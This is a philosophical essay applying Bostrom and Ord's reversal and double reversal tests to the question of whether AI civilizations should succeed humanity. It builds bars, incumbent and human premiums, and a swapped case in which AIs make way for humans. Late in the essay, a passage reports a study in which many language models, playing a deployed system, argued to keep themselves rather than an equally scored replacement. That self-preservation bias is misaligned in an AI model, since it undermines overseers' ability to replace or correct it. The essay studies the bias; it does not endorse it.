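# The reversal test and status quo bias in judging AI successors to humanity

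## The reversal test and the question about AI successors

AI succession is the replacement of humanity by AI systems as the beings who make up and direct civilization. Some technologists and philosophers would accept it, but many of them would do so only if the AI civilization were clearly better than the human future it displaced. They would reject one that was only as good, which raises the question of why the human future should be preferred when the two are equally good.

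Perhaps there is a good reason to favour the human future, such as that it is ours or that nobody could undo the handover. Or perhaps the people who favour it suffer from status quo bias, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord (2006) define in *The Reversal Test* as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the existing state of affairs. In experiments, people tend to hold on to whatever they received first, but they may simply have grown fond of it, which is not a mistake. Bostrom and Ord are interested in the error of wrongly judging one option better than another because it is already in place. A person makes this error if they conclude that the human future must contain more good than its rival solely because humans got here first, but not if they would grieve for humanity.

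### The bar

The expected value of a future is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. If an AI civilization has a 50% chance of being worth 300 on some scale and a 50% chance of being worth 0, its expected value is 150, the same as that of a human future certain to be worth 150.

Call the civilization already there the incumbent. A judge's bar is the lowest ratio of the newcomer's expected value to the incumbent's at which that judge accepts replacement. With a bar of $b$, the judge accepts when

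$$V_{\text{newcomer}} \geq b \times V_{\text{incumbent}}.$$

A judge with a bar of 1 would accept an AI future that is just as good as the human one. A judge who thinks the human future is worth 150, and would accept an AI future only if it were worth at least 300, has a bar of 2. The ratio makes sense only if both futures have positive value and the scale has a true zero, and hardly anyone could put a number on their own bar. Even a rough idea of it is useful, because it separates doubts about how good an AI future would be from a demand that it be better than the human one.

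Anyone who worries that AIs might have no experiences should assign the AI future a lower expected value, since there is some chance that it contains nothing of value. The worry doesn't also justify raising the bar for that future, because that would count the same doubt twice. The question about the bar arises only when the AI and human futures still have equal expected value after all such doubts have been counted.

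### Who asks for more than parity

The disagreement is at least a decade old. At Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life forms, as Scott Alexander recounts in *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024). The philosopher Derek Shiller has since defended replacement, arguing that artificial creatures could have better lives than people. For Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel attended a September 2025 symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences, where she met people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. She calls the movement's members "AI successionists", people who see AI as humanity's rightful heir and would hand the world over to it even if humans went extinct.

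The label "AI successionism" excludes many people who want posthumans to replace our species. Torres (2026) points out in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that these people want the posthumans to be transformed human beings, and reject successionism. AI succession would instead replace humans with beings who were never human.

Daniel Faggella, who organized the symposium and runs an AI research and publishing firm, told the audience that humanity is a torch carrying the flame of consciousness. He asked why we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and produce kinds of bliss and moral value beyond human imagining. He calls such an AI a "worthy successor". In a passage that TechTarget quotes, he defines it as an entity that surpasses "all of humanity" in capability, intelligence and power to survive, and therefore in moral value.

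That means a successor must be worth more than humanity, but Faggella does not say how much more, so even slightly more would be enough. The comparison is also slightly imprecise, because a successor would displace the human future, which might be far better than humanity is today. Faggella may expect that future to be short. He told TechTarget that if artificial general intelligence arrives, humanity will most likely fade out not long afterwards, and that he hopes for "a nice way of bowing out".

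Samuel's answer to the successionists is that value is always value to someone, "and we're valuable to us". But if a judge gives the human future extra points for being ours, the bar drops to 1 only because that future's score already includes her preference for humans. For the bar to measure this preference, the scale has to count a joy or a discovery the same whoever has it. A human judge can use such a scale even if she agrees with Samuel that there is no cosmic vantage point. She can rate each future by her own standards and leave out only the weight she gives to its being hers.

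Alexander's conditions are more detailed than Faggella's, and most of them affect the expected value of the AI future rather than the bar. He compares two stories. In one, AIs with factions, monuments and their own art settle the galaxy while humans stay on Earth or die out. In the other, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. He thinks a real AI civilization's place between these depends on whether the AIs are conscious, whether they exist as distinct individuals, and whether they have art, science, philosophy and curiosity. A civilization with none of these traits would be far from parity.

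He then supposes that the AIs pass on every count, and still finds "a residual core of resistance" in himself. To bring it out, he imagines an alien fleet coming to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are, and presumably conscious, with hopes and dreams of their own. Alexander bets that even Page would say we should use a clever trick to defeat them if we had one. This is a poor test of the bar because the aliens come to kill, and Alexander's objection is to the killing. He thinks that rights to life, liberty and property trump the aliens' merits. He adds that he would be most willing to accept replacement by an AI that did not want to replace us by force, so his bar for a peaceful succession could be close to 1.

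*Why I am not a successionist*, a post on an online forum, makes the plainest demand that a successor be more than humanity's equal in value. The writer concedes that it would be hard to justify a definition of value on which only biological humans count, but opposes succession anyway, out of "a preference toward my own kind". The writer would not have family members killed or sterilized so that smarter, kinder, happier people could take their place, and would rather see human descendants spread over the planets more slowly and with less total value than an AI successor could achieve. The writer could accept very gradual change if each generation endorsed the next, and thinks a worthy successor would be worth building if human extinction were close to inevitable, but does not say how much better a successor would have to be to make up for an avoidable replacement.

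Some people are at the other end. Faggella interviewed the cosmologist Martin Rees in *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, and if the title fairly reports Rees's opinion, AIs being conscious would be enough for us to step aside. Taken literally, that is a bar below 1, since conscious AIs might well make a worse future than humans would.

Nobody on this list says that the human future deserves extra weight because it is the status quo. Alexander appeals to rights and the forum writer to kinship. These may be their real reasons, or they may be justifications they give for a preference that has some other source. Introspection will not settle which, and Bostrom and Ord's test is meant to be a better way to find out.

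### Raising and lowering intelligence

Bostrom and Ord wrote about human enhancement. They ask whether using a medically safe and affordable genetic technique to raise human intelligence would have good long-term consequences on balance. They leave aside other moral considerations, such as a rule against interfering with the unborn. Alexander's objection to replacement by force, so far as it rests on rights, would fall outside their test for the same reason. Nobody can work out the answer to their question, because we cannot predict what a more intelligent humanity would do, and even if we knew all the consequences, we might not know whether they were good overall. People therefore rely on intuition, which can be biased.

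Critics of enhancement suspected that cleverer people might get bored sooner, compete more fiercely or invent worse weapons, and that the enhanced might oppress everyone else. Some thought that if everybody gained equally, nobody would gain at all. To supporters, these objections looked like prejudice against the new. Critics could reply that supporters were prejudiced in its favour, which would leave the dispute unresolved.

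Bostrom and Ord reverse the question and ask whether it would be good to *lower* everyone's intelligence by some equally safe method. Nearly all the critics would say no. But then they believe that a little more intelligence would make things worse and so would a little less, which would mean that humanity happens to have just the right amount.

In its general form, the reversal test applies when people think a proposed change to a parameter would have bad consequences overall. They then consider a change to the same parameter in the opposite direction. If they think that would also be bad overall, "the onus is on those who reach these conclusions to explain why" no change to the parameter could improve matters. If they cannot, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

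The reasoning behind this is about curves. Let $G(\lambda)$ be how good the consequences for society are when the parameter, here average intelligence, has the value $\lambda$. A local optimum is a value from which a small step either way makes $G$ smaller: the top of a hill, though not necessarily of the highest hill. Anywhere on a slope, a small step $\delta$ changes the outcome by roughly

$$G(\lambda+\delta)-G(\lambda)\approx G'(\lambda)\,\delta,$$

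and this changes sign when $\delta$ does. If a small step up makes things worse, a small step down makes them better. Only on a hilltop do both steps lead down, and a curve over a wide range of values typically has few hilltops and a great deal of slope. Without some special reason, it would be a coincidence for the actual level of human intelligence to sit on one of them.

The reversal test only shifts the burden of proof, because a parameter's present value is sometimes the best one, whether by coincidence or for a special reason. Bostrom and Ord say explicitly that the test does not show that preferring the status quo is always unjustified. A critic can meet the challenge by giving a good reason why the present value is best, or avoid it by supporting the opposite change. Bostrom and Ord think the philosopher Michael Sandel may support the opposite change in the case of genetic enhancement.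 He opposes enhancement because he thinks parents should be "open to the unbidden", and he seems to believe that parents already have too much influence over what their children are like.

In *Beyond Therapy*, the President's Council on Bioethics, an advisory body to the US government, raised the worry that much longer lives might be worth less, and wondered whether we had already lengthened them too far. It then said that it would not favour shortening lives, and that it did not regard the present lifespan as ideal. Bostrom and Ord reply that if the council thinks both longer and shorter maximum lifespans would be worse, it should give an argument for that.

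Bostrom and Ord infer that anyone whose considered judgement changes after the test was biased before it, which seems to go further than the logic of the test allows. People change their minds in response to a clever question for many reasons, including that they cannot think of the right answer in time. The test as worded also fails to catch the bias toward change that critics of enhancement might allege in its supporters. A person who welcomed both more and less intelligence would be claiming that humanity's current level is worse than the levels just above and below it, which is as rare as a level that is better than both.

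### Four ways to defend the status quo

Bostrom and Ord consider four reasons that a critic of enhancement might give, and argue that none of them succeeds for intelligence.

One possible reason to favor the status quo is evolutionary adaptation. If a different ratio of heart size to body size had served our ancestors better, evolution would probably have produced it, so anyone who claims that the average human heart is too small needs to explain why it didn't. This argument is weaker for intelligence, because modern life makes demands that life on the savanna did not, food for a larger brain is now easy to get, and evolution selects for reproduction rather than for lives that go well.

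Transition costs are a second reason, and a critic can appeal to them without claiming that the status quo is best. For example, few people doubt that the metric system is better than the units used in the United States, yet the costs of switching may outweigh the benefits. For intelligence, Bostrom and Ord expect costs such as new school curricula, which a society would bear once in return for a permanent gain.

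The argument from risk is that the possible losses from a change may be much larger than the possible gains. Bostrom and Ord answer that the gains are uncertain too, and that uncertainty favours keeping things as they are only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could have foreseen some of the dangers, but could hardly have imagined benefits such as literature and music.

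The last defence comes from person-affecting ethics, the view that outcomes matter through what they do to people who exist, or who will exist whatever we choose. On that view there may be no general reason to bring cleverer people into being, however good their lives. Bostrom and Ord point out that enhancement could also benefit people alive now. Practically everyone agrees that it would be foolish to eat lead paint and become duller, so they have to explain why becoming a little sharper would not be good. Bostrom and Ord admit that this argument is harder to apply to very large enhancements, since a person might change so much that they become somebody else. To deal with this defence and with transition costs, they also devised the double reversal test, an extended version that adds a natural threat to the status quo that later goes away.

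A defence of the status quo can pass the reversal test, as their example of height shows. Suppose we could make everyone four inches taller. Clothes, buildings and vehicles fit people of present sizes, and extra height would bring no obvious benefit to justify replacing them. Making everyone shorter would cause the same trouble. A person can therefore give a good reason for rejecting both changes, which removes the suspicion of bias.

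The four considerations are not equally useful for judging AI succession. The expected values of the two futures already include risk, and they also include transition costs if the judge has counted those against the AI future. If the two futures are still equal after that, neither risk nor transition costs can justify requiring the AI future to be better. Person-affecting ethics might, because it denies that the good lives AIs would have give us a reason to build them, and making those lives better does not obviously change that.

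The test is also hard to apply to AI successors for a more basic reason. Bostrom and Ord propose it for continuous parameters, and they warn in a footnote that its verdict becomes less definite when the change is very large. If a large increase and a large decrease are both bad, it follows only that a local optimum lies somewhere in the wide range between them, which is unsurprising. Replacing humanity is as large a change as one could make, and it has no opposite to compare it with. With only two civilizations to choose between, it would be no coincidence if the existing one were better, so the argument that the status quo is unlikely to be a local optimum no longer applies. We can still change perspective by swapping the roles. We can imagine that AIs have long run civilization and someone proposes to replace them with humans.

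## An AI civilization asked to make way for humans

Suppose that AIs have run a flourishing civilization for thousands of years. They are conscious, and they have friendships, sciences and arts. They took nothing from humans, who have never existed. Another species built the first AIs and then died out. The AIs have now worked out how to create and raise humans, and somebody proposes that humans should take over. The AIs would stop making new AIs, those already alive would live out their lives in peace, and a growing human population would gradually inherit everything. The human civilization would have the same expected value as the AI civilization it replaced. Would this handover be acceptable?

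In the original case, humans stop having children, everyone alive lives out their life, and AIs of equal expected value take over. In the swapped case, AIs are there first and humans take over in the same way. The two cases should differ only in who is there first. The AIs must therefore grow old and die about as fast as people do, or they would never make room for anyone. In both cases the incumbents willingly do whatever the judge recommends. For the two futures to count as equal, the newcomers' future must also be good enough to make up for the sadness of people who wanted children, or of AIs who wanted successors. The AIs must not have pushed humans aside in the past, because a judge might then favour the humans to right an old wrong.

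Some people who would refuse to make way for AIs will hesitate here too. An AI that has spent its life adding to an ancient science would see no young AIs take up the work, and the new civilization would be no better than the one it replaced. Other people will be glad that humans get their turn. We can learn little from either reaction until we compare it with the same person's reaction to the original case.

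Searches found no published work that applies the reversal test by name to AI succession, so the swapped case and the arithmetic below are new constructions based on Bostrom and Ord's idea. The closest precedent found was *A reflection on the posts I have written*, an online essay against the view that AI policy should aim chiefly to preserve or empower humanity. Its author suspects that this view comes from "a bias that automatically favors human beings over artificial entities". That would differ from status quo bias, since a person who had it would still favour humans in a world that AIs had long run. Humans are the incumbents in the original case, so we could not tell from that case alone which bias someone had.

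### Two bars for one judge

Suppose a judge accepts AIs replacing humans only if the AI future is worth at least $K$ times the human one, and accepts humans replacing AIs only if the human future is worth at least $M$ times the AI one. Both futures must again have positive value, because if the incumbent were worth −50, a multiple of 2 would allow a replacement worth −100.

Suppose the judge favours whichever civilization is already there by a factor $s$, the incumbent premium, and favours humans by a factor $h$, the human premium. When humans are the incumbent, both factors count in their favour, and the judge accepts AIs only if

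$$V_{\text{AI}} \geq s \times h \times V_{\text{human}}.$$

When AIs are the incumbent, $s$ counts for the AIs and $h$ for the humans. The judge then accepts humans if $h \times V_{\text{human}} \geq s \times V_{\text{AI}}$. The two bars are therefore

$$K = s \times h, \qquad M = \frac{s}{h}.$$

Multiplying the bars gets rid of $h$, and dividing one by the other gets rid of $s$:

$$s = \sqrt{KM}, \qquad h = \sqrt{K/M}.$$

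A premium of 1 means that the judge favours neither side. An $h$ below 1 would mean that she favours AIs, and an $s$ below 1 that she favours newcomers. The table applies the formulas to four imaginary judges. Its last two columns give the lowest value each judge would accept in a replacement for an incumbent future worth 150.

| Judge | $K$ | $M$ | $s$ | $h$ | Least AI future accepted | Least human future accepted |
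|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 150 | 150 |
| Ben | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 300 | 300 |
| Cleo | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 300 | 75 |
| Dan | 3 | 1.2 | 1.90 | 1.58 | 450 | 180 |

Ada accepts any newcomer that is at least as good as the incumbent. Ben has a pure incumbent premium, because he requires any newcomer, human or AI, to be twice as good. Cleo has a pure human premium. She does not care who was there first, and would replace an AI civilization with a human one that was only half as good. Dan has both premiums. His incumbent premium is about 1.90, the square root of the product of his bars (3.6), and his human premium is about 1.58, the square root of their ratio (2.5).

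In a debate about AI succession, Ben and Cleo would agree, since both refuse any AI future worth less than twice the human one. In the AI civilization, they would disagree. If they were offered a human future worth 200 in place of an AI future worth 150, Cleo would accept and Ben would refuse. A charge of status quo bias could be fair to Ben, but it would not apply to Cleo, even though they agree on the question people actually argue about.

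Any two positive bars yield some $s$ and some $h$, so the arithmetic cannot show that a judge really thinks in these terms. Take a fifth judge, Eve, who loves the human civilization she belongs to and would give it up only for an AI civilization at least twice as good. She does not wish to bring humans into a world that never had any, and she has no special regard for established civilizations in general. Her bars are $K = 2$ and $M = 1$. The formulas split her attitude into an incumbent premium of 1.41 and a human premium of 1.41, though she has neither.

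Two further cases would reveal this. In the first, somebody must choose whether to start a human civilization or an AI one on an empty planet. There is no incumbent, so a judge's bar for choosing the AIs should equal her $h$. In the second, one alien species could replace another. Neither side is human, so her bar should equal her $s$. Eve would answer 1 in both cases, and their product is 1, but she demands 2 in the original case. The rest of her bar comes from her attachment to one particular civilization.

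### What a yes or a no can prove

People who cannot put a number on how valuable a newcomer would have to be for them to accept it can usually still say whether they would accept one of exactly equal value. Their answers are less informative than a number would be.

If a judge refuses both replacements at parity, the bars $K$ and $M$ are both above 1. Their product is then also above 1, so $s > 1$. Since $M = s/h$, $s$ is also greater than $h$, so the judge gives more weight to being there first than to being human.

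A judge who refuses to replace either civilization with the other is not necessarily biased. Bostrom and Ord use "status quo bias" only for an irrational preference, and favoring the existing civilization may be rational for at least two reasons. One is conservatism about value, the view that we have reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when something somewhat more valuable could replace it. The other is that a civilization that has ended is hard to bring back. Both reasons apply to an AI civilization as well as a human one, so they would lead a judge to refuse both replacements, just as status quo bias would.

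Now take a judge who refuses to let AIs replace humans but welcomes humans replacing AIs. Here $K$ is above 1 and $M$ is below 1, so $h$ must be above 1. Her answers are not a sign of status quo bias, because in the swapped case she would overturn the status quo even for a newcomer that is no better. She may still have an incumbent premium $s$ that is smaller than $h$. For example, $K = 3$ and $M = 0.9$ produce the same two answers, with $s$ about 1.64 and $h$ about 1.83. So do $K = 1.5$ and $M = 0.5$, but $s$ is then about 0.87, which is a mild preference for change.

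Someone who would let AIs replace humans and humans replace AIs gives no extra weight to whichever civilization already exists. Someone who would allow only the first replacement favours AIs.

Researchers have used a similar design to look for human-like biases in AI language models. To test for status quo bias, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) gives a model two options, one marked as the status quo, then repeats the choice with the other option marked, in case the model simply likes one option better. The test registers bias when the model prefers the marked option both times. It would miss a judge with bars of 3 and 0.9, who chooses humans whichever option is marked, although she demands a good deal more of newcomers than Cleo would with the same human premium. When someone strongly prefers one option, detecting the incumbent premium requires the bars themselves,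 or at least several questions with different values.

The swapped case can also check whether people mean the reasons they give. The forum post *Why I am not a successionist* calls the preference for one's own kind "hardwired in me from biology". That sounds like Cleo's human premium, which would suggest welcoming humans in the swapped case. But the comparison with family points toward refusing both replacements. People who would never trade their relatives for better ones do not usually think their relatives are entitled to take a stranger's home while the stranger's line dies out. Someone who thinks about kinship this way could hold that it is also acceptable for AIs to prefer their own kind. Similarly, Samuel says that we are valuable to us, and an AI in the swapped case could say the same about AIs. A judge who reasons this way has an $s$ above 1 because they respect loyalty on either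 side, not because they favor the status quo.

Another forum post, *A case against successionism for Galaxy-brain Gavin*, relies on the Lindy effect, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it can be expected to last. Life on Earth has developed from primordial soup to modern civilization, whereas an AI that becomes able to destroy humanity will probably have improved itself by much less. The post concludes that humanity is more likely to keep evolving and flourishing, and AI more likely to stagnate or perish.

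A long track record affects the expected value of keeping the incumbent, so a judge should have counted it before agreeing that the two futures were equal. But suppose she gives it as her reason for requiring the successor's future to be better than the incumbent's. In the swapped case the AIs have the long record and the humans have none, so the same rule of thumb favours keeping the AIs. If she then lets the humans replace the AIs when the two futures are merely equal, the record was not her real reason for requiring more of an AI successor.

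### Swapping compared with reversing

Bostrom and Ord's simple reversal test applies to people who believe a change would have bad consequences overall. Someone who accepts that an AI future has the same expected value as a human one cannot believe this about AI succession. If she still opposes it, her objection is not about consequences, so the test does not apply. The swapped case, in which an AI civilization is asked to make way for humans, therefore needs its own rule: anyone who rejects an equally good successor in both cases should explain why being there first matters.

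We could try to rescue the original test by finding a continuous parameter. The obvious candidate is the share of AIs in the population, $\lambda$, which is 0 for a purely human civilization and 1 for a purely AI one. $G(\lambda)$ is again how good things are at each value. Succession then becomes a long series of small increases in $\lambda$.

Both civilizations sit at the ends of the range, which is a problem for the reversal test. From $\lambda = 0$ we can only go up, so there is no opposite step to consider. It also wouldn't be a coincidence for an end to be the best place, since a curve that always slopes the same way has its highest point at an end. Someone who rejects a small step away from each end need only believe that mixed civilizations do worse than pure ones. They might, if humans and AIs quarrelled over land, law and who was in charge. Our two cases have equal value, so $G(0)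 = G(1)$, but this doesn't determine the values in between. A judge who fears the middle years should count them against the handover, and she has already done so if she agrees that the newcomers' future is equally good.

Skipping the middle by making the change all at once does not help either, because the test is not very informative about very large changes. Bostrom and Ord also mention a limitation that closely fits succession. Suppose we care about equality and must decide whether to raise or lower the intelligence of someone with average welfare. Both changes would make society less equal, even though they move intelligence in opposite directions. Likewise, a flourishing civilization ends whether AIs replace humans or humans replace AIs. A judge who objects to that can reject both replacements without believing that the status quo happens to be optimal.

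Stipulating that the outcomes have equal value means giving up the argument about local optima, but it also rules out one defense of the status quo. Nobody knows how value varies with human intelligence, so a person who rejects both an increase and a decrease may be right that the present level is best. If the outcomes are equally valuable, a person who rejects both changes cannot defend her refusal that way. She must be refusing because of something other than the total value of the outcomes, or because she does not believe the stipulation.

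In practice, there would also be more than two options. Humans and AIs might share a civilization permanently, or AIs might settle other planets and leave this one alone. Bostrom and Ord suggest that when there are several policies, one could in principle apply their test to each pair. In the swapped case too, a judge could compare a purely human civilization with a shared one, and then ask whether a long-established shared civilization should give way to a purely human one. Her premiums might be quite different in this comparison, because neither humans nor AIs have to die out when their civilizations merge.

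### Clarke's and Nordmann's criticisms

The philosopher Steve Clarke criticised the test in *The Reversal Test, Status Quo Bias, and Opposition to Human Cognitive Enhancement* (2016). He argued that the test needs rewording, that Bostrom and Ord should have been clearer about the burden of proof it imposes, that they missed a way of meeting this burden, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they thought. All these points matter at least as much for AI succession as for enhancing human intelligence.

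The test's wording is the easiest part to change. The original refers to bad consequences, and for the reasons above, this must be replaced with a reference to refusing an equally good newcomer.

It is harder to say what the burden of proof requires, because a defender of the status quo might have to give either a reason to think that the present state is best or a reason not to leave it. Bostrom and Ord say that the burden falls on people who hold that a parameter is at a local optimum. But they also accept transition costs as an answer, and those are only a reason not to leave the present state. In the swapped case, where an AI civilization is asked to make way for humans, only reasons of this second kind can be relevant, since we have already agreed that neither civilization is better.

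A judge who refuses to let AIs replace humans, and also refuses to ask an AI civilization to make way for humans, can have a different reason for each refusal. "Humanity is my family" may explain the first but cannot explain the second. For the second, she could say that outsiders have no business asking a peaceful civilization to disappear. Having two reasons is respectable, though it invites suspicion if she thought of the second only after someone asked her about the AI civilization. A single reason that mentions neither humans nor AIs, such as conservatism about value, would explain both refusals. Bostrom and Ord do not include it among the four defences of the status quo they consider, so their list is too short, at least for the case of succession.

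Succession is a yes-or-no change, so it falls outside even the range of circumstances in which Bostrom and Ord claim their test applies. One can still ask people for the reasons behind their views on succession, but without presuming that they probably have none.

In *If and Then*, Alfred Nordmann (2007) attacks speculative ethics about nanotechnology in general. He observes that most technology adapts the world to people's physical and mental limits, whereas the technology in these debates is supposed to change people to reduce or remove those limits. An objection associated with him is that human traits can't be adjusted separately. Memory, attention, mood and character depend on one another, so it may be impossible to increase intelligence without changing anything else.

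The best reply is that the reversal test does not need separate parameters. Bostrom and Ord say they do not assume intelligence is a single attribute, and that one could apply the argument to specific abilities such as verbal fluency or memory. If a treatment that improves memory also makes people anxious, we can count the anxiety among its consequences. The parameter is then the dose of the treatment, and $G$ measures the value of all the dose's effects.

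This reply works only if the opposite change really is the opposite. Let $x$ stand for the whole list of a population's traits, $u$ for the direction in which the improving treatment moves them, and $v$ for the direction in which some other treatment moves them when it makes people duller. For a small dose $\varepsilon$, the changes in value are roughly

$$\varepsilon\,\nabla G(x)\cdot u \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon\,\nabla G(x)\cdot v,$$

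where $\nabla G(x)\cdot u$ is the rate at which things get better as we move in direction $u$. The two are sure to have opposite signs only when $v = -u$, that is, when the second treatment takes people back along the path of the first. Eating lead paint does not do that. It damages many things that a memory drug would leave alone, and both the drug and the paint could easily make life worse. Nordmann's objection therefore weakens the reversal test for real treatments with side effects of their own, without touching the idealised case in which a society can move up and down the same path.

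The swapped case exchanges whole civilizations, so it does not depend on adjusting human traits one by one. But it assumes that we can change which civilization is there first and leave everything else alone, which can be doubted on the same grounds. An established civilization has ancestors, customs, old buildings and half-finished projects that a proposed one lacks, and $s$ measures the extra value a judge places on all of these together with being there first. If Ben's premium of 2 comes from his respect for long histories, it may be reasonable. It is status quo bias only to the extent that he favors an option merely because it is already in place.

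Nordmann also complains more broadly that much ethical debate consists of imagining an incredible future and then solemnly endorsing or condemning it, which wastes a limited supply of ethical concern and makes thought experiments look like foresight. The swapped case fails by that standard, since it is far more incredible than a memory drug. But nobody offers it as a forecast. It serves as a control condition, as in an experiment, so nobody has to expect it to happen. Nordmann's complaint has more force when applied to whether people can think about the case clearly enough for their answers to mean anything.

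### Whose estimate of equal value?

Whether the two civilizations are equally good depends on who is judging. A human judge might value each at 150, while the AIs, by their own standards, value their civilization at 150 and the human one at 100. The AIs could then refuse to make way without applying any incumbent premium. A bar of 1 would be enough for them to refuse, because they value the human civilization less than their own. $K$ and $M$ can be compared only if they come from one judge using one scale.

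Even then, the judge may not believe what we tell her. Suppose that Ada, who has no premium of either kind, privately halves any figure she hears for the value of an AI civilization, perhaps because she doubts that AIs feel anything. Before she lets AIs replace a human future worth 150, she will need to hear that their civilization is worth 300. In the swapped case, if we tell her that the AI civilization is worth 150, she will take it to be worth 75 and accept a human future worth 75 in its place. Her bars will then be 2 and 0.5, the same as Cleo's, and we would wrongly conclude that she has a human premium of 2.

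If she instead halves the figure for any newcomer, because it has only a forecast and not the record of an established civilization, she will want 300 from both humans and AIs. Her bars will then look like Ben's.

If a judge multiplies every stated AI value by some factor $e$, the bars she reports change from $K$ and $M$ to $K/e$ and $M \times e$, so their product stays the same. Steady doubt about AIs therefore distorts the human premium but not the incumbent premium, which helps when the main interest is status quo bias. Doubt about newcomers inflates the incumbent premium $s$ and leaves the human premium unchanged. Before we conclude that a judge is attached to the status quo, we therefore have to check that she isn't just allowing for the chance that the forecast is wrong, which the expected value already includes.

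There is some evidence that judges change their verdict on a comparison when the result matters to their own side, though it concerns AI models and software upgrades. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) gave 23 language models 1,000 invented scenarios in which a new system could replace an old one. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the old system and once as the new one. The test scores were the same both times, with the new system ahead on average by up to five percentage points. In over 40% of scenarios, most of the models recommended keeping the old system when they played the old system and switching when they played the new one. The rates ran from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast that does not reason before it answers.

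In the role of the deployed system, biased models brought up switching costs and operational risks that were not in the scenario. In the role of the candidate, with the same scores in front of them, they dismissed such costs as negligible. The bias was strongest when the options were nearly equal, with the candidate ahead by less than two points. More reasoning reduced the bias, from 76.6% of scenarios for the version of Qwen3-30B that does not reason at length to 33.2% for the version that does. Some of the effect may be obedience, since a model told that it is the candidate may interpret this as an instruction to argue for the candidate.

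People judging AI succession could do something similar. If someone agrees that an AI future is equally good after counting all the downsides, and then says that the handover might go wrong, she has withdrawn her agreement. Asking people for their reasons as well as their answers would reveal some of these cases.

The experiment by Migliarini and colleagues measures loyalty to one's own side, which is closer to Cleo's premium than to Ben's, rather than status quo bias. They kept the incumbent fixed and moved the judge from one side to the other, whereas the swapped case keeps the judge fixed and changes which side is the incumbent. A model that always preferred the deployed system because it was deployed would recommend keeping that system whichever role the model was given. The researchers call that pair of answers "Legacy Consensus" and count it as logically consistent.

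The difference matters for how we put the swapped case to people. They have to answer as themselves, humans looking at a civilization of AIs. Suppose we instead ask Cleo to imagine that she is one of the AIs, and she adopts an AI's loyalties along with its position. She will now favour AIs by a factor of 2, as she used to favour humans, and will refuse any human future worth less than 300. Her bars come out as 2 and 2, the same as Ben's, so her pure loyalty to her own kind looks like attachment to the status quo. The arithmetic can't separate the two because we changed the judge's loyalties and the incumbent together.

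She may not be able to do that well. She knows that if humans had no more children, the last school would close and nobody would be left to speak Portuguese or play the cello. She can't list similar losses for the AIs. We can tell her that their civilization is worth 150, but the number will not make her feel its loss, and Bostrom and Ord suspect that what we can vividly imagine affects our judgement of a change. If so, she will probably accept too little in exchange for the AI civilization. Her $M$ will be too low, which makes her human premium look larger than it is and her incumbent premium look smaller. Human judges may therefore have more status quo bias than their answers to the swapped case indicate.

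Considering two alien species instead partly guards against bias toward humans. A judge who knows equally little about both has no loyalty to either and nothing familiar to miss. If she still wants the newcomers to be clearly better, loyalty to humans cannot be the reason.

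## AI heirs of a dying humanity: the double reversal test

People struggle to feel the loss of an AI civilization that never existed. Bostrom and Ord's second test, the double reversal test, suggests another way to imagine a world that belongs to AIs, because it begins with a disaster that happens to us.

### Poison in the water

In Bostrom and Ord's story, a hazardous chemical gets into the water supply. Nobody can remove it, and there is no other water to drink. It will cause mild brain damage that makes everyone a little less intelligent. Scientists have recently developed a safe and affordable gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage. Surely people should take it. They do, and they stay as intelligent as they were.

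Many years later, the chemical is about to vanish from the water. People's brains will gradually recover, and since the therapy is permanent, they will end up cleverer than they were before the disaster. Keeping intelligence at its old level would now take deliberate action, such as pouring more poison into the water or giving everyone minor brain surgery. Bostrom and Ord think this would be absurd. They conclude that if it is good to leave the water alone, it would also have been good to take the therapy had the water always been clean, because the consequences are the same.

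The general test is for people who think that raising or lowering a parameter would be bad either way. Suppose a natural factor threatens to move the parameter in one direction. Would it be good to intervene to keep it where it is? If so, suppose the factor is later about to disappear. Would it be good to undo the intervention? If not, Bostrom and Ord say, there is a strong prima facie case that the intervention would have been good even without the natural factor.

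The test separates two things people mean by the status quo, the present level of the parameter and whatever happens if nobody acts. These usually coincide, but when the poison vanishes, the level rises unless people act to keep it where it was. Somebody who valued the old level for its own sake should therefore want to restore the poison.

Bostrom and Ord claim that the double reversal test already accounts for the defences critics could raise against the simple reversal test, including transition costs, risk and person-affecting reasons. A person deciding whether to poison the water again can consider the new school curricula, the dangers of a cleverer population and the interests of everyone alive. If she still refuses, she has judged that these considerations do not justify going back.

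Bostrom and Ord accept that the two situations may differ in ways unrelated to their consequences, such as the distinction between acting and allowing. They also consider two ways the consequences might differ. People who took the therapy during the disaster might have grown used to the idea, or enhancement in a world without poison might set a more dangerous precedent. They think the first effect would be small. Against the second, they imagine a series of poisonings, each followed by a therapy and then a recovery, until people are far cleverer than they are today. They ask at what point anyone should have refused the therapy or kept the poison.

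The test again gives a different result for height. If something threatened to make everyone shorter, we might have reason to take growth hormone, and to stop once the threat passed, because we would want to return to our old height. Nobody, by contrast, would want to restore their brain damage.

### What it costs to go back

Philosophers have made little use of this test. In 2016, Clarke knew of nobody who had applied it in print, though he knew of two critics, Nordmann and Christian Weidemann, whose chapter *Towards a Heuristic for Nanoethics* appeared in 2009. Weidemann's objection concerns transition costs, and counting them separately for each decision shows why they are a problem.

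Let $B$ be the benefit of higher intelligence, $A$ the cost of adapting society to it, $E$ the cost of giving everyone the therapy, and $R$ the cost of putting the poison back. When the poison is about to vanish, leaving the water alone yields $B-A$, and restoring the old level yields $-R$. People should leave the water alone if

$$B-A>-R,\qquad\text{or}\qquad B>A-R.$$

If the water was never poisoned, the therapy yields $B-A-E$, so it is worth having only if

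$$B>A+E.$$

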